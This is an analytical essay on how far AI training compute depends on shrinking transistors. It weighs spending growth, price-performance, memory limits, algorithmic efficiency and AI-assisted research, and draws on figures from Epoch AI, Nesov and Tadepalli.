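Denser transistors doubled the speed. Packaging, which let Nvidia join two dies, nearly doubled it again. The third gain came from better use of each transistor, mainly through faster clocks and more circuits specialised for matrix multiplication. Training with 8-bit numbers adds roughly a fourth doubling. Transistor scaling supplied about one of the four doublings in speed per chip.

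Buyers pay for the second die, so speed per square millimetre is a better guide to price-performance. This measure rose 4.3-fold in four years, or 44% a year, which is close to what Epoch AI measured per dollar. About half of that came from density, which grew by roughly 20% a year, almost the same rate as between Ampere and Rubin. If transistors had stopped shrinking, price-performance would have grown about 1.49/1.2 = 1.24-fold a year.

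Density still helps so much, even though the cost per transistor has roughly stopped falling, because silicon is a small part of what an AI chip costs. A wafer holds about 60 chips the size of Nvidia's H100. If the wafer costs $20,000 and half the chips work, the silicon in each working chip costs about $670. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 in 2025 at $26,000. The rest pays for memory, packaging, design and Nvidia's profit, and denser silicon spreads all of these over more transistors. Moore made much the same argument in 1965 about the cost of a package.

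The estimate of 1.24 is probably too high for the long run, because specialised chips tend to depend on better transistors once their designs have matured.

Profit margins also affect the price of computing. According to Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e provides 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays only what its suppliers charge, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. If computing per dollar improves by 49% a year, a gap that size equals more than two years of progress. Competition could give other buyers some of this saving, but the gain would happen only once.

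### Is there still room in the hardware?

In 2021 the blogger Veedrac argued that physics was nowhere near stopping the growth of AI hardware. The industry's roadmap to 2028 implied a billion transistors per square millimetre, about 20 times as many as in Nvidia's chips at the time. After that, engineers could stack the circuits. A block 30 millimetres square and 4 millimetres thick, with 100 layers of logic, would hold about 100 trillion transistors. Companies could also spend more. Veedrac estimated that $10 billion spent on a single model would buy about 100,000 wafers' worth of processors.

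Veedrac's argument has held up much better on spending than on transistor density. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But Rubin has 210 million transistors per square millimetre, so density would have to grow almost fivefold by 2028 to match the roadmap that Veedrac used. TSMC plans an increase of about 20% for its next node. Readers also objected that AI chips were already short of power, and Veedrac later conceded that the argument should have included energy efficiency. A chip with a hundred layers of logic would also be extremely hard to cool.

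Constantin was more pessimistic. She expected transistors to stop shrinking around 2030 and saw three ways for progress to continue. Stacking and packaging might raise density at least tenfold by 2030, specialised chips might be up to ten times faster, and other kinds of switch, such as optical ones, might bring anywhere from no improvement to a 1,000-fold improvement. So far, progress has come from the first two.

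The tightest limit Constantin considered was memory. A processor spends much of its time waiting for data, and the rate at which memory could supply data had grown only 30-fold in 20 years, while processors had become 90,000 times faster. If developers let the time spent on memory double at most, she calculated, training compute could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. In that case, GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040.

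OpenAI is already selling GPT-6.2. Nesov estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it knows of, took 5 × 10²⁶, 25 times as many. The calculation failed mainly because companies split training across far more chips, each with its own memory, and because manufacturers found faster ways to connect memory to processors. Constantin had listed several such workarounds, including stacked memory and algorithms that fetch data less often.

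Stacked memory and advanced packaging, not the supply of logic dies, limited the production of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Shrinking transistors further would have done little to relieve that shortage.

### If spending stops growing

More than half of the growth in training compute comes from larger budgets. The table uses the rates above to show what happens to training compute as the sources of its growth run out.

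| What still grows | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow 2,000-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 5 | 5.2 months | 4.7 years |
| Everything except transistor density | 4.2 | 5.8 months | 5.3 years |
| Spending and price-performance | 3.6 | 6.5 months | 6 years |
| Price-performance only | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 19 years |
| Price-performance without denser transistors | 1.24 | 3.2 years | 35 years |

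If spending stays constant and training runs stop getting longer, training compute will double every 1.7 years, about four times more slowly than now. If transistors also stop shrinking, it will double every 3.2 years. Measured in doublings per year, the first change removes 75% of current growth and the second another 11%. AI companies therefore have much more to fear from investors refusing to increase funding than from the end of transistor scaling. Once budgets are flat, however, about half of the remaining growth depends on transistors.

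In a similar calculation in 2025, Nesov compared the computer that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the one OpenAI was due to have in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. He found a 160-fold increase in speed, or 3.55-fold a year. The cost of such computers was growing 2.35-fold a year. The Abilene machine was priced at $22 billion to $28 billion, so at that rate its successors would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought $140 billion was just about plausible, but $770 billion was impossible unless AI had become far more useful by then.

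Between 2022 and 2028, the largest training runs might grow 2,000-fold. With flat budgets and price-performance improving 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. Natural text would also be scarce. One plausible design for a 2028 model would need 1,400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), several times more than developers can collect without heavy repetition.

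Some readers thought the slowdown would be milder. One expected chip production to keep growing 1.3-fold a year and hardware to improve 1.2-fold a year, which gives combined growth of 1.56-fold a year and brings the date forward to about 2045. Another pointed out that Nvidia's margins could shrink. Nesov replied that this would cut the cost of a training system by 60% at most, saving less than three years.

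Spending showed no sign of slowing by November 2026. Anthropic's spending on computing was quadrupling each year, and OpenAI's was tripling. Google's parent company, Alphabet, expected to invest about $205 billion in AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

But the arithmetic behind Nesov's forecast still holds. Epoch AI points out that the leading labs have been growing faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. That share can't exceed 100%, and the total computing power of new AI chips grows only 2.5-fold a year. Price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, so worldwide spending on the chips must be growing about 1.7-fold a year. AI companies' investment is already close to $1 trillion a year. If it grew at the same rate for four more years, it would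 reach about $8 trillion, or roughly 7% of current annual world output. That could happen if AI sharply raised economic output, but otherwise growth in spending will probably have to slow by about 2030.

### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress can make up for some of the lost hardware growth. The number of operations needed to match AlexNet has fallen about 3-fold a year, according to Genewein and colleagues. For newer models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year. At 3-fold a year, efficiency doubles every 7.6 months, more than three times as fast as Moore's Law.

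Prices have fallen even faster. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and competition between sellers rather than better algorithms.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Training compute grows about 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold, so effective compute grows about 15-fold. If spending and training time stayed constant, it would grow 4.5-fold a year. It would grow 3.7-fold if transistors also stopped getting denser, and 3-fold if hardware stopped improving altogether. By this calculation, denser transistors supply only about 7% of the current doublings in effective compute.

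Genewein and colleagues also estimated that if investment stopped growing, the cost of a fixed AI task would still fall at least 4-fold a year. At a 4-fold annual decline, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. If chips also stopped improving, leaving only the 3-fold annual gain from better algorithms, the job would cost about $1.4 million.

All these calculations assume that algorithmic progress would continue at the same rate without more hardware. That is doubtful because each improvement tends to take more research than the last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that AI researchers have already used up some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Developers also need computing power to test their ideas, and research and development takes up most of what AI companies spend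 on computing, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Nobody has measured how strong this dependence is. One of Nesov's readers guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding both computers and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve within two or three years. A 3-fold yearly gain would then become 1.7-fold. With constant spending, effective compute would grow 2.6-fold a year, or 2.1-fold if transistors had also stopped shrinking.

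A public contest suggests that small experiments can still achieve a lot. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, a 32-fold speedup on the same hardware. Some of the tricks probably work only in the contest. But METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that an improved training procedure from the contest, called Muon, was later used to train the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

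### AI that improves chips and AI research

Several AI companies expect their models to make up for any loss of hardware progress. AI can help by designing better chips and by doing AI research.

Genewein and colleagues cite an AI system that has already improved circuits in production chips. Such improvements mostly increase the number of operations each transistor performs and do little to make transistors smaller. New hardware also takes a long time to build, however quickly AI designs it. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI.

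Software can improve much faster. Four recent records in the training contest went to entries credited to AI agents, although METR warns that the agents may have known relevant ideas from their training data. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI already automates a major part of AI research because it writes and tests much of the code. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the final stages of training for a smaller model from fairly vague instructions. But writing code faster doesn't necessarily speed up research, since researchers still have to choose good experiments and wait for the results.

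Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. In October 2026 it reported no significant overall speed-up in its research, based on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI was writing more than 75% of its production code, but people still had to work on about 88% of the changes, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). An internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase in pace was not statistically significant. If an acceleration of that size proved real and lasting, it would more than make up for the end of transistor scaling, but not for flat budgets.

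In late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI-assisted improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). This does not necessarily contradict the October report, because Google had released more models in between. But the report is better evidence, because it included measurements and Kavukcuoglu was promoting the company's products.

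Direct tests of research ability have been less encouraging. Epoch AI found that models fell far short of matching a recent training method that people had devised. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes another 2026 experiment, in which two agents worked on open-ended research questions. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, and when reviewers criticised their findings, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. In November Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

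#### Could software progress sustain itself?

Tadepalli studied whether AI could keep accelerating its own development with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the model, this requires two kinds of progress. AI has to get more research done on the same chips (efficiency), and it has to take over more of the tasks that only people can do (capability). For each kind, Tadepalli calculated a return, which is the number of doublings that one doubling of all research so far produces. Progress accelerates only if

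the smaller of the two returns > 1

If the return is below one, the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them. The central estimate of the return was 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for the latter. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations.

The answer depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. When the simulations are ranked by their rate of efficiency progress, software progress sustained itself in 85% of the fastest fifth and in none of the slowest fifth. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out the computing that researchers need for training and experiments, and this need could lower the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration below 49%. It is therefore too early to count on AI research to replace hardware progress, or to rule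 it out.

### Which forecasts depend on smaller transistors

Forecasts for the next few years hardly depend on transistor scaling. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers continued exponential growth in computing, data and algorithms technically feasible until about 2030. If density stopped growing today instead of rising 20% a year, training compute in 2030 would be about half as large, a delay of a little over five months if training compute grows 5-fold a year.

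The true effect would probably be smaller, because density will grow more slowly than 20% a year in any case. imec's roadmap implies about 10% a year and TSMC's plans about 6%. The chips of 2028 will also use manufacturing processes that already exist or are nearly complete. The end of transistor scaling would therefore barely affect the field that relies most on computing for several years, which is strong evidence against the slowdown claim over that period.

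Forecasts for the 2030s and 2040s depend much more on transistor density, especially if budgets have stopped growing. With constant spending from 2030 to 2045, training compute would grow about 400-fold if price-performance kept improving 1.49-fold a year. It would grow about 100-fold if density instead grew at the rate on imec's roadmap, and about 25-fold if density didn't grow at all.

One scenario in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) assumes that AI that greatly exceeds human abilities needs 100 times as much computing as human-level AI. With constant budgets and no computing to spare, progressing from human-level AI to the more capable AI would take about 12 years if price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year and about 21 years if it grows 1.24-fold.

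A slowdown in price-performance most affects forecasts of what a fixed sum will buy, because larger budgets can't make up for it. Kurzweil's predicted dates, for example, require price-performance to double every nine months, but it now doubles every 1.7 years, even though transistors are still shrinking.

Forecasts based on self-sustaining software progress depend least on transistors shrinking further, because they assume the number and quality of chips stay the same. If these forecasts are right, AI could advance quickly even after transistors stop shrinking. However, researchers will need more computing power if experiments turn out to be the bottleneck, and the price of computing will matter again.
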